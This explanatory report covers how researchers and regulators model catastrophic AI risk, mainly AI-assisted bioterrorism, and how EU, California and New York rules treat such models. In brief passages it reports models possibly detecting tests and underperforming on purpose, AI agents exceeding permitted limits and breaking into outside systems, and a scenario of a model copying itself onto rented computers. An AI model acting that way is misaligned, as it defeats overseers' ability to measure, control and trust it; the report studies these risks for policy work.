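Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median probability was 0.1% without AI and 0.6% in the main scenario, and their estimate of expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000 a year. GovAI's online summary of the work gives these probabilities instead of Righetti's own.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reviewers had read a draft containing his estimates and reasons. Individuals still disagreed so much that some of their 90% ranges did not overlap. Their uncertainty also grew along the chain, with the typical range covering a factor of 10 for the number of capable people, 100 for the probability of an epidemic and 1,000 for the number of deaths.

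### Safeguards and screening in numbers

For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a larger panel of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters, without showing them Righetti's answers. The top event was a human-caused epidemic in 2028 with more than 100,000 deaths. This epidemic is deadlier than the one Righetti considered, but anyone could cause it, so the two sets of probabilities are not directly comparable.

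The median expert estimated the annual risk at 0.3%. The median estimate rose to 1.5% assuming language models had reached several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. With safeguards on the AI models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, it fell to about 0.4%. The two policies together would therefore remove about nine tenths of the increase. This fraction is approximate because the median answers to different questions may come from different experts.

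These two policy levers act on different parts of Righetti's model. Safeguards can remove only the help that AI gives, while screening makes an attack harder for everyone, including people who never use AI. Suppose, with invented effects, that safeguards keep nine in ten attackers from getting any help, and that screening halves everyone's chance of success outside the laboratory. In the main scenario, with the same rounded inputs as before, the results would be:

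| Policies | Annual probability of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| None | 1.4% |
| Screening | 0.69% |
| Safeguards | 0.29% |
| Both | 0.15% |

With both in place, the risk is slightly lower than the 0.17% without AI. No safeguard on an AI system could achieve that alone. The experts' estimate of 0.4% is above their starting point of 0.3%, which suggests they expected the policies to work less well than in this example.

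### Working back from a tolerable harm

A developer can also turn the calculation round and ask how good its safeguards have to be. Clymer and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how to do this. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Theirs includes an "uplift model", which has three steps:

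1. Estimate the existing risk without the AI assistant, from the time it takes to cause harm and the number of novices willing to spend that time.
2. Estimate the risk with the assistant deployed, first without safeguards and then with them.
3. Subtract the first estimate from the second.

Harm can be measured in deaths or money. The important input is how long a user needs to get around the safeguards, which the developer measures by having testers try. Safeguards that testers can beat may still work if beating them takes more time than most attackers will spend.

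A developer can turn a limit on harm into a target for the tests. To use invented numbers, suppose the existing risk is 1,000 expected deaths a year, an assistant without safeguards would raise it to 5,000, and the developer will accept an increase of no more than 500. The safeguards then have to prevent 3,500 of the 4,000 extra deaths, leaving one eighth. If half of the remaining attackers give up each time the required effort doubles, which is close to Righetti's estimate, the effort has to double three times. An attack that would take one month with an unprotected assistant would have to take eight months with the safeguards in place.

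The target depends on the assumption that each attacker has to find a weakness alone. If someone publishes a method that works, others can find it in minutes, and the developer has to fix the weakness before many people use it. The calculation also treats the other tools available to attackers as fixed. If they can download a similar model without safeguards, the protected assistant adds little risk and its safeguards prevent little harm.

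Murray and colleagues raise a more general problem with putting numbers on safety cases. High confidence in the conclusion requires extremely high confidence in every claim it depends on, because the probabilities multiply, as they do in Carlsmith's chain of premises.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

There is no direct evidence for most of these factors, but one trial has tested whether AI helps novices succeed in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with or without mid-2025 language models. The trial was preregistered and is the largest public one of its kind. Earlier hands-on studies were rare, and they were short or had ten participants or fewer.

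Of the novices with AI, 5.2% succeeded on the main outcome, compared with 6.6% of those without it. The two groups were about the same size, so this is roughly four people compared with five. A rough 95% interval for the effect of AI runs from a decrease of 10 percentage points to an increase of 7. The trial gives fairly good evidence that these models did not produce the ten-point rise in Righetti's scenario, though its tasks and conditions differed from the ones he specified. It does not rule out a five-point rise, which would nearly double the success rate.

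In an unplanned analysis, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical single task about 1.4 times as likely, though the uncertainty interval includes the possibility of no effect. If the improvement were real and applied at every step, it would multiply the chance of completing three independent tasks by about 2.7. The main outcome shows no sign of such an improvement, but so few people succeeded in either group that a real effect could easily have gone undetected.

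The 6.6% in the group without AI is well above the 1% that Righetti assumed for science graduates. Using it in the earlier calculation would raise the probability of an epidemic without AI from 0.17% to 0.40%. That is probably too high, because people in a trial have a working laboratory and a reason not to give up. Still, a single trial can lower an estimate of uplift while raising the estimate of baseline risk.

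The Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compares the result with earlier predictions by experts and forecasters, and reports that the superforecasters were more accurate than specialists in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the result, most participants slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028, and their answers moved closer together.

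They also predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. With Righetti's rounded inputs, multiplying only the graduates' laboratory success by five makes an epidemic 1.9 times as likely. The increase is far less than fivefold because most of the risk in his baseline comes from PhDs. The two results are not fully independent, since the Institute helped to run Righetti's survey.

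### Evidence on newer models

The trial's failure to find an effect is weak evidence about how much the models of 2026 can help, because they are more capable than those the novices used. But one explanation for the result may still apply. Before the trial began, language models already did better than experts on written biology tests, including tests of laboratory problem-solving, but such tests do not measure whether a novice asks the right question, recognises a good answer or can carry it out by hand. The condition that raised the estimated risk to 1.5% in the Institute's survey included a score on a test of this kind, so a model could reach that score without making novices much more successful in practice.

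*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) finds a similar gap across several generations of models. Scores on a virology test rose from about 30% for a 2024 model to about 52% for a 2026 one, while findings on uplift went only from "no significant uplift" (Mouton and colleagues at RAND, 2024) to "modest". Measured uplift over a whole attack stayed low and did not rise steadily from model to model. One possible reason is that newer models sometimes detect that they are being tested and may do worse, on purpose or by habit, which would make the measurements too low.

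The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer trial with people, which involved no laboratory work. Novices had five hours to write a plan with the help of either Beam or another AI model, Kimi K3. The sample was small, one participant's result was far from the others, and the difference between the models was not statistically significant. The developers conclude that neither model gives novices material help, but the trial can't support that because it compared the models only with each other, not with what novices could do alone.

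No published laboratory trial appears to have tested novices with the models of 2026. A new trial would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 5% to 10%. The trial by Hong and colleagues had about 76 in each group.

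## What the EU Code of Practice and US state laws ask of risk models

Researchers built the models described so far mostly on their own initiative, but some developers now have a legal duty to do similar work. In the European Union (EU), companies with the most advanced AI models must assess the large-scale risks those models create. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce this duty since 2 August 2026. California and New York have passed laws that define a catastrophic harm precisely enough for it to be used as the top event in a risk model. None of these rules sets the probability at which a risk becomes intolerable.

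### From a scenario to a decision about release

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers, the companies that put AI models on the market, if their models carry "systemic risk". The act presumes that a general-purpose model carries this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Independent experts wrote a Code of Practice, published by the Commission in July 2025, that describes one way to fulfil the duties. Signing it is voluntary, but providers that don't sign have to comply by other means. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories.

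The part of the Code that deals with risk, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, takes a provider from scenarios to a decision:

| Stage | What the provider must do | What is left to the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios (Measure 2.2) | Develop "appropriate" scenarios for each systemic risk | How many to write, and in how much detail |
| Modelling (Measure 3.3) | Model each risk with methods that are at least state of the art, building on the scenarios | Which method to use |
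| Estimation (Measure 3.4) | Estimate the probability and severity of harm | Whether to answer in numbers or words |
| Acceptance criteria (Measure 4.1) | Define measurable tiers of capability and apply a safety margin | Where the tiers lie and how wide the margin is |
| Decision (Measure 4.2) | Proceed only if the risks are acceptable | The first judgement of whether they are |

The Code lets providers express a risk estimate in almost any form. Its examples include a label such as "moderate", a grid that pairs "unlikely" with "high" impact, and a percentage range with a range of damage in euros. Suppose two providers each believe their model adds a 0.5% yearly chance of a disaster costing €1 billion. One reports "unlikely, high impact" and the other reports the figures. An official could compare only the second estimate with a numerical limit.

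The decision to release a model depends mainly on the capability tiers. At least one tier must be beyond the model's capabilities, and the provider must estimate when a future model will pass the highest tier its existing models have reached. The safety margin must allow for tests that underestimate the model, later improvements, and people who get round the safeguards. The provider must also justify how its tiers keep each risk and the overall risk acceptable. This is hard to do without some kind of risk model, because a capability tier alone doesn't imply a particular probability of harm.

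If a risk is unacceptable, the provider must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and may have to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before release, the provider also sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report gives the provider's reasons for going ahead and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold.

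### The meaning of "state of the art"

Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code does not define which modelling methods are state of the art, and that specialists have not agreed on this either. One provider could use SaferAI's kind of scenario model while another used a Bayesian network or the bands of Wisakanto and colleagues, and an official would struggle to compare their results.

"State of the art" is also a relative standard. Jan and Charbel (2025) argue in *A call for better risk modelling* that the best current methods have severe flaws. If so, a provider could use the best method available and still not know whether its AI model is safe enough to release.

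Under the Code's recitals, which guide its interpretation, a provider can use a less advanced method if that is enough to rule out the systemic risk conclusively. New methods that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently count as advances in the state of the art. The recitals do not specify whether a provider needs a fault tree or can use a table of labels. The standard may rise in practice, because once one provider has submitted a numerical model of biological risk, others will find a one-word rating harder to defend.

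### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The duties have applied since August 2025, with a transition period for models already on the market. In August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models itself and request corrective measures, as Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*.

The AI Office's first known step was to request information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set of requests concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Providers of systemic-risk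 models also received questions about Article 55, which requires them to assess and reduce systemic risk.

A request does not mean that a company has broken the law, but the Commission can fine it for incorrect or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can run its own evaluation of the model. The Commission is building secure test environments for these evaluations, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

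On 11 September, after several incidents in which AI agents exceeded their permitted limits, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with particular incidents.

Enforcement would be harder against a provider that answers every question fully but has chosen very permissive tiers. Martino Lena argues that the AI Office has little power over the definitions it enforces. Providers still largely decide what "safe" means, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. Disclosure would help, but the law sets no limit on probability, so the Commission would still have to show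 that the provider's own criteria fail to keep the risk acceptable, which requires independent risk estimates.

### Risk models made for the regulator

The Commission has hired outside experts who can help produce such estimates. In 2025 it opened a €9 million tender, as MLex reported in *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025). The tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, divides the work into six lots, five of which cover particular risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and sociotechnical risks.

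For each of these risks, the European Commission asked contractors to hold workshops with the AI Office and produce a risk model, scenarios and corresponding thresholds. The results are meant to inform later evaluations, so the choice of tests depends on the modelled pathway to harm. Contractors also develop evaluation tools that only the Commission will have, which makes it harder for a provider to prepare an AI model for the tests.

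The research organisation FAR.AI leads the work on CBRN threats. It will supply threat models, benchmarks and assessments of leading AI models, according to its announcement, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. SecureBio (2026), another consortium member, names SaferAI and GovAI among its partners, so organisations that have already published models of cyberattacks and computer worms are now helping the regulator. The Commission has contracts with METR, EquiStamp and Epoch AI for work on loss of control, The Irish Times reports in *‘You should freak out’*.

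### The harms that California and New York define

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks, share their assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

*California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the harm must also come from a single incident in which the model does one of several listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon or evading its developer's control. An analyst could place the listed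 behaviours under an OR gate as the first level of a fault tree.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The governor signed an amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendment brought some key definitions into line with California's (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), so the 100-death threshold may no longer apply.

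To turn California's definition into a complete top event, an analyst has to add a period, such as one year, and decide what "materially contribute" means. The meaning chosen can change the estimated risk a lot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly probability of such an incident is 1% without AI and 1.2% with it, and that every attacker uses the AI. If any substantial help counts as a contribution, the AI contributes to the whole 1.2%. If only its uplift counts, the contribution is 0.2 percentage points, a sixth as much.

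Existing models don't fully cover the risks in California's definition. SaferAI's models estimate average yearly damage, not the probability that one attack will cause more than $1 billion in damage. Righetti's top event, an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths, excludes most of the incidents that the definition covers.

Neither law sets a tolerable probability, so one developer might set the threshold for a "material" risk at a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in 100. According to Davis Polk, both laws require developers to publish a framework that explains how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk.

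No federal law covered frontier models when New York amended its act in March 2026, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the American approach as led by the states. The original act passed during a debate over whether federal law should override state rules on AI. Under New York's act, a new state office can approve federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for reporting incidents.

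### Turning a limit on risk into a limit on capability

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) propose that companies set a tolerable probability of harm, called a risk threshold, and use it to help set the capability thresholds that developers already use. For example, a company might decide that its AI system must not raise the probability of a certain amount of cybercrime damage by more than a stated number of percentage points. The company would then base its decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

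Invented numbers show how the derivation could work:

1. The company decides that its system may raise the yearly probability of a cyberattack causing over $1 billion in damage by at most 0.1 percentage points.
2. It estimates the baseline. If 20 groups a year attempt such an attack and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the yearly probability is about 0.2%.
3. It calculates how much help would use up the allowance. If AI affects only the chance of success, that chance could rise by half, which would bring the yearly probability to 0.3%.
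4. It asks experts which test result would correspond to that much help. That result, less a safety margin, becomes the capability threshold.
5. It tests each new system, and adds safeguards or holds the system back if the result crosses the threshold.

If safeguards keep four in five groups from getting any help, the remaining groups' chance of success could rise by 250% without exceeding the allowance. The capability threshold for a well-protected system could therefore be higher, provided the safeguards work as well as the company thinks.

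Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably, so they recommend using risk thresholds indirectly for now. Nuclear regulators made a similar compromise when they adopted a benchmark for core damage alongside their goals for deaths. However, if the estimate used to set a capability threshold is wrong, the threshold will be wrong too. If 60 groups attempt the attack in the example instead of 20, a system at the threshold would add 0.3 percentage points of risk, three times the limit, and testing the system would not reveal the mistake.

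The total increase can also be much larger than the limit for each developer. The experts who led drafting of the Code's chapter on risk assumed that 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. If ten providers each added the full 0.1 percentage points, and their models helped with different attacks, the total increase would be about one percentage point.

### What developers publish

Developers have mostly adopted capability thresholds without first setting a limit on risk. Jackson and colleagues describe company frameworks in which crossing a threshold triggers a response, such as a pause in deployment or stronger security. The thresholds are largely qualitative, so readers can't tell what probability of harm a company will tolerate.

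Few public analyses quantify the pathway to a developer's threshold. In one from outside the companies, Righetti put a number on each step between a laboratory trial and OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Providers may have given the AI Office more detail in their confidential reports, but without public estimates, outside researchers cannot check whether two companies' thresholds allow similar amounts of risk.

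### Intended uses and complex systems

EU law already requires makers of medical devices to state what a device is for and then assess the hazards of that use and of foreseeable misuse. This approach, like Khlaaf's proposal to assess a system within its intended conditions, suits AI systems with a narrow purpose better than general-purpose models.

A deeper objection is that listing pathways misrepresents how complex, adaptive systems fail. Attackers and defenders change tactics both during an attack and from month to month, so blocking one pathway may lead attackers to find another. Jackson and colleagues accept that current methods cannot handle all the variables and interactions that matter. AI capabilities also tend to improve together, which makes the steps of an attack depend on one another. Agent-based models, which simulate many actors responding to one another, can represent some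 of this adaptation, but they need assumptions about how each actor behaves.

Defenders of risk models can reply that others can at least audit stated assumptions. In the earlier example, anyone who learns that 60 groups attempt the attack can see which number to correct and how the threshold should change, which they couldn't do with a rating of "moderate". Jackson and colleagues also think building a model is useful even before anyone adds numbers, because it exposes gaps in the evidence. The Code requires providers to report when a justification would stop holding, which could serve the same purpose if they name specific conditions, such as a rise in the number of attackers.

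This reply is convincing for the assumptions that analysts write down, but auditing those assumptions may not reveal a pathway the analysts left out. An auditor could confirm every number in an incomplete fault tree and still approve a dangerous system.

### Choosing the harm, building the model and checking it

California's elected legislators chose which harm the law covers but left developers to decide how much risk of it to accept. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are ultimately the most appropriate people to set risk thresholds. That seems right, because developers profit from a release while other people bear much of the harm, and no single company can control the total risk from all companies.

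Some participants in the workshop held by Jackson and colleagues wanted developers to build the first version of a risk model. If developers do, the AI Office's contractors can build a second version without relying on the developer's choices. If the two versions disagree, officials will at least know which assumptions to question.

Checking a risk model requires access to the AI. Under the Code, providers generally have to give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of an AI model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they can normally delay publication of the findings by at most 30 business days. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading companies, and in its *Call for participants*, the European Commission asked experts for advice on embedded evaluations. An evaluator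 with full access to the AI still cannot tell how many groups want to attack a power grid, so someone with knowledge of criminals or terrorists has to check that part of the risk model.

Independence may be hard to arrange because so few organisations do this work. METR, for example, has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon, and now also works for the Commission. This suggests it could be hard to keep advisers and auditors apart, as the workshop's participants wanted, though METR's roles do not necessarily conflict. Assigning evaluators to companies at random is one possible safeguard. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* records that the AI Office has also held a workshop on how qualified and independent evaluators should be.

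Workshop participants also considered a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which compares independently built models and presents an overall view to governments. The IPCC's need for consensus has exposed it to political pressure, and its reports have tended to understate the pace of climate change. A body for AI would face similar pressure from governments and companies that benefit from low risk estimates. For incident data, participants pointed to NASA's reporting system for American aviation, which gives companies a neutral place to send information they hesitate to share with a regulator.

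Checking all this also requires staff. The AI Office can draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute publishes with the Code, the experts who led the drafting called for 100 staff in the Commission's AI safety unit and warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years. A unit of that size probably could not examine a separate risk model for each of them unless the Commission narrows the group of models covered.

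## Estimating how far a policy would lower the risk

A government can set a precise limit on risk and still not know which policy would keep the risk below it. Three studies from 2026 address this problem. One starts from a hypothetical catastrophe and works backward to the decisions that allowed it. In another, experts rated different kinds of law and policy. In the third, experts estimated the probability of catastrophe with and without mitigation. None of the three uses a fault tree or a Bayesian network to work out what a particular policy would do.

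### Supposing that the attack has happened

In a pre-mortem, people assume that something has gone wrong and then explain how. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, applies this exercise to a cyber, biological or chemical attack and examines which mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to it. It ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack will occur.

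One of the researchers, the computer scientist Stephen Casper, explained the work in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* The top event is a terrorist incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, the same thresholds as in California's law. Casper expects the attacker to use either a poorly safeguarded closed model, which people can reach only through its developer, or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. An attacker has to trick a closed model into helping, but can remove an open-weight model's safeguards or find a copy from which somebody else has already removed them. Casper says a search of Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models, turns up 15,000 such copies.

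He recommends that developers of closed models combine several layers of protection. They can keep hazardous biology out of the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor inputs and outputs, and watch for users who keep returning to dangerous subjects. He thinks a developer who does all of this well can make a model very secure, though not perfectly so. A model that can help with legitimate virology can probably also help with harmful virology, so restricting harmful uses also restricts legitimate ones. Developers of open models have far fewer reliable safeguards.

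Closed and open models are alternative routes to an attack, like those in the invented fault tree, so better safeguards on closed models would leave the open ones available. Predictions like Casper's can help set an upper limit on how far a policy would lower the risk. Suppose that 40% of the risk comes from closed models and 60% from open ones (invented figures). Perfect safeguards on every closed model would then remove at most 40% of the risk, and less if some attackers switched to open models. But a prediction about how an attack would happen does not give the probability that one will happen, so nobody could tell from it whether removing that 40% is worth a thousand dollars or a billion.

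The ceiling also changes with time. Casper estimates that open models are about six months behind closed ones, and expects open models to match the cyber abilities of closed models such as Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol around Christmas 2026. If he is right, safeguards on a closed model keep a given ability away from attackers for about half a year. That delay could still be valuable if software companies use it to fix their security flaws. Casper thinks a major attack will happen eventually, and he describes the aim of risk management as making catastrophic incidents less frequent and easier to endure.

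*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) goes further in using scenarios without probabilities. It argues that ranking AI threats by likelihood is a poor basis for planning, because new abilities can appear abruptly and experts disagree by orders of magnitude about when advanced AI will arrive. A government can instead take a scenario, such as an unreleased model copying itself onto rented computers, and ask who would detect it, which agency would be responsible and what legal powers that agency would need. If no agency has the power to shut down the rented computers, officials can discover this without knowing how likely the scenario is, but without likelihoods they will have more trouble deciding which of twenty such gaps to close first.

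### Rating eleven kinds of law and policy

*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a Delphi study that RAND ran in January and February 2025. Over three rounds, 24 American experts in AI technology and policy assessed 11 categories of measures that could give developers reasons to make a catastrophe less likely. They judged the desirability and feasibility of most categories to be uncertain.

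| Most promising | Least promising |
|---|---|
| Incentives to find and disclose risks | Mandatory audits |
| Voluntary safety standards | Government restrictions on particular actors |
| | Mandatory safety standards |

The experts grew more sceptical about the feasibility of most categories as the rounds went on. They thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years. Romanosky and colleagues conclude that decision-makers may do better with measures that don't need the federal government, and suggest well-designed disclosure programmes and legal protection for researchers who look for risks. They also expected progress to depend partly on the states. California's law on frontier AI took effect less than a year after the survey.

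Because the ranking also reflects feasibility, a higher-ranked measure would not necessarily reduce risk more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that mandatory audits would cut the risk by 30% but have a 10% chance of becoming law, while voluntary standards would cut it by 5% and have an 80% chance of adoption. The expected cut is 3% for audits and 4% for voluntary standards, so a campaigner might reasonably choose the standards. A legislature that has the votes to require audits should choose the audits, which would cut the risk six times as much. Low feasibility ratings can also go out of date quickly, and the experts gave theirs before the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems.

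### Probabilities with and without mitigation

A much larger Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), did collect probabilities. The project, led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. It covered 24 risks, ranging from loss of privacy to weapons, and each expert rated only the risks they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant outcomes such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or the collapse of democracy worldwide.

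The experts estimated the chance of a catastrophic outcome from each of 24 risks under two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations carry on as they are and add no new AI-specific measures. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make sensible and cost-effective efforts to address the risks. In the first scenario, the experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. In the second, all 24 stayed at 5% or more, and five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power.

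For some of the risks, the published averages show how much of the probability the experts expected mitigation to remove:

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 43% |
| Centralisation of power | 18% | 11% | 39% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% | 47% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

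"Competitive dynamics" means developers or states racing to build AI and releasing unsafe systems as a result. Racing helps cause the other risks in the table, yet the experts expected mitigation to remove more of the risk from racing than from anything racing causes. They may be right, since dangerous capabilities could appear without a race. But the survey treated the 24 risks as separate items, so the experts didn't have to estimate how a slower race would change the others.

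The risks also overlap. An AI system that helps somebody make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the chance of at least one catastrophe, and they warn against calculating it from the 24 figures. That chance would depend heavily on how the risks are connected. Eighteen independent risks of 10% each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe, while 18 risks that always occurred together would give 10%.

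The probabilities may be too high. The experts were specialists in AI risk, and people who volunteer for such surveys may worry more than their colleagues do. Specialists also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but for a far worse catastrophe (one tournament specified 800 million deaths), so they don't show whether the experts' probabilities are too high. Saeri and colleagues consider their results consistent with those of forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten.

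The definition of a catastrophe creates another difficulty because it covers harms of very different sizes. Most of the severity levels in Wisakanto and colleagues' workbook are based on a rate of $10 million per death. At that rate, a million deaths amount to $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. Two experts could both have answered 10% even if one pictured an expensive cyberattack and the other a pandemic.

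The comparison between the scenarios is weaker still. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of pragmatic mitigations short, and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different packages of policies. They did not ask which mitigations would work or what they would cost. The survey suggests that experts think something can be done but that it will not be enough. A minister could not use it to choose between a law on audits and a law on screening DNA orders. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey on biological risk is more useful here because its questions named two specific policies.

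MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a web page about the study, nevertheless argues that voluntary action by developers is insufficient and that AI needs enforceable rules. This seems to contradict the RAND panel, which ranked voluntary standards near the top and mandatory ones near the bottom. Both could be right if mandatory rules would work better but are hard to pass in the United States. Neither survey tested whether mandatory rules would work better.

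### What an overall judgement hides

Experts can estimate a policy's effect directly or factor by factor, the same choice that SaferAI and its critic disagreed about for estimating a total. Direct estimates let a survey cover 24 risks in the time it would take to build a careful model of one, but they cause problems when someone wants to combine or compare policies.

Suppose that experts judge two measures separately and expect one to cut a risk by 40% and the other by 50%. The combined effect could be any of these:

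| How the measures are related | Risk removed by both together |
|---|---|
| Every attack that the weaker measure stops, the stronger one would stop too | 50% |
| Each stops its share of attacks independently of the other | 70% |
| They stop entirely different attacks | 90% |

A fault tree would help an analyst tell which row applies. If the first measure keeps attackers from getting a usable AI model and the second improves defences at the target, the second row is a reasonable first guess. If both measures make it harder to bypass the safeguards on the same commercial model, the first row is probably closer to the truth. Without the tree, an official who sees 40% and 50% in a report may simply add them.

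Rating measures one at a time can also understate their combined effect. If attackers have two equally good routes to a harm and will take whichever is open, closing either route alone achieves nothing, but closing both prevents the harm completely. Experts who rate the two measures separately would correctly score each at zero, and both would end up at the bottom of the ranking. Some of the policy categories that RAND's experts rated may depend on each other in a similar way. For instance, an audit is worth more when there is a standard to audit against.

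A later survey could avoid much of this by specifying each package of measures and asking experts about the routes as well as the total. They would estimate how much of the risk passes through each route, how much of it a measure would block and how many attackers would then change route. These questions are harder to answer, and the answers would still be guesses, but the answers would show where the experts disagree, as SaferAI's separate factors do.

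### Break-even analysis

Sometimes nobody can give a credible probability for the catastrophe at all. An analyst can then turn the question round and calculate how much a policy would have to lower the probability to be worth its cost:

required reduction in annual probability = annual cost of the policy ÷ loss from the catastrophe

To break even, a policy that costs $2 billion a year and guards against a loss of $1 trillion must lower the annual probability of that loss by 2 ÷ 1,000 = 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points, which means preventing one such catastrophe every 500 years on average. If the loss were $500 billion, the required reduction would double to 0.4 percentage points.

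The calculation needs no estimate of the existing risk, but interpreting the result does, because a policy cannot remove more risk than there is:

| Annual probability without the policy | Share of the risk the policy must remove |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | Impossible |
| 0.2% | All of it |
| 1% | 20% |
| 5% | 4% |

Experts may find it easier to say whether the annual risk is above or below 0.2% than to give a figure for it. If they all think it is far above 0.2%, the policy needs to be only moderately effective, and they don't need to agree on the exact number. If some of them put it at 0.1%, the disagreement matters and is worth more research.

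A policy that affects only one route has to reduce the risk from that route by a larger share to break even. Suppose that the annual risk is 1% and that 30% of it comes from closed models. Safeguards on those models can lower the risk by at most 0.3 percentage points. According to the table, a policy that costs $2 billion has to cut the total risk by 20%, so the safeguards would have to stop two thirds of the attacks that use closed models.

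The same calculation works for the experts' answers in the survey by Saeri and colleagues. For weapons and cyberattacks, a fall in the five-year risk from 21% to 12% means a fall in the annual risk from about 4.6% to 2.5%, or 2.1 percentage points, if the risk is the same each year. If a catastrophe costs $100 billion, the mitigations would be worth about $2.1 billion a year. If it kills a million people, and each life is valued at $10 million, they would be worth about $210 billion a year. The survey put both outcomes in the same category, so a government can't use it to decide which of these two budgets is right.

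The cost in the formula should include more than public spending. For example, if developers remove virology from their models to prevent attacks, medical researchers lose a tool. A policy may also prevent smaller harms, in which case it doesn't need to lower the risk of the largest one as much.

### Weighing the best case and the worst

Regulators in the United States faced unknown probabilities long before they had to think about AI. In 2003, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued instructions for analysing the costs and benefits of regulations. When the science is too uncertain for probabilities, agencies may present several plausible scenarios and discuss in words which is most likely. In *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, the legal scholar Farber (2022) objects that the instructions give no guidance on how to construct the scenarios or what to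 do with them afterwards. He worries that agencies will give catastrophic risks little attention because they can't quantify them.

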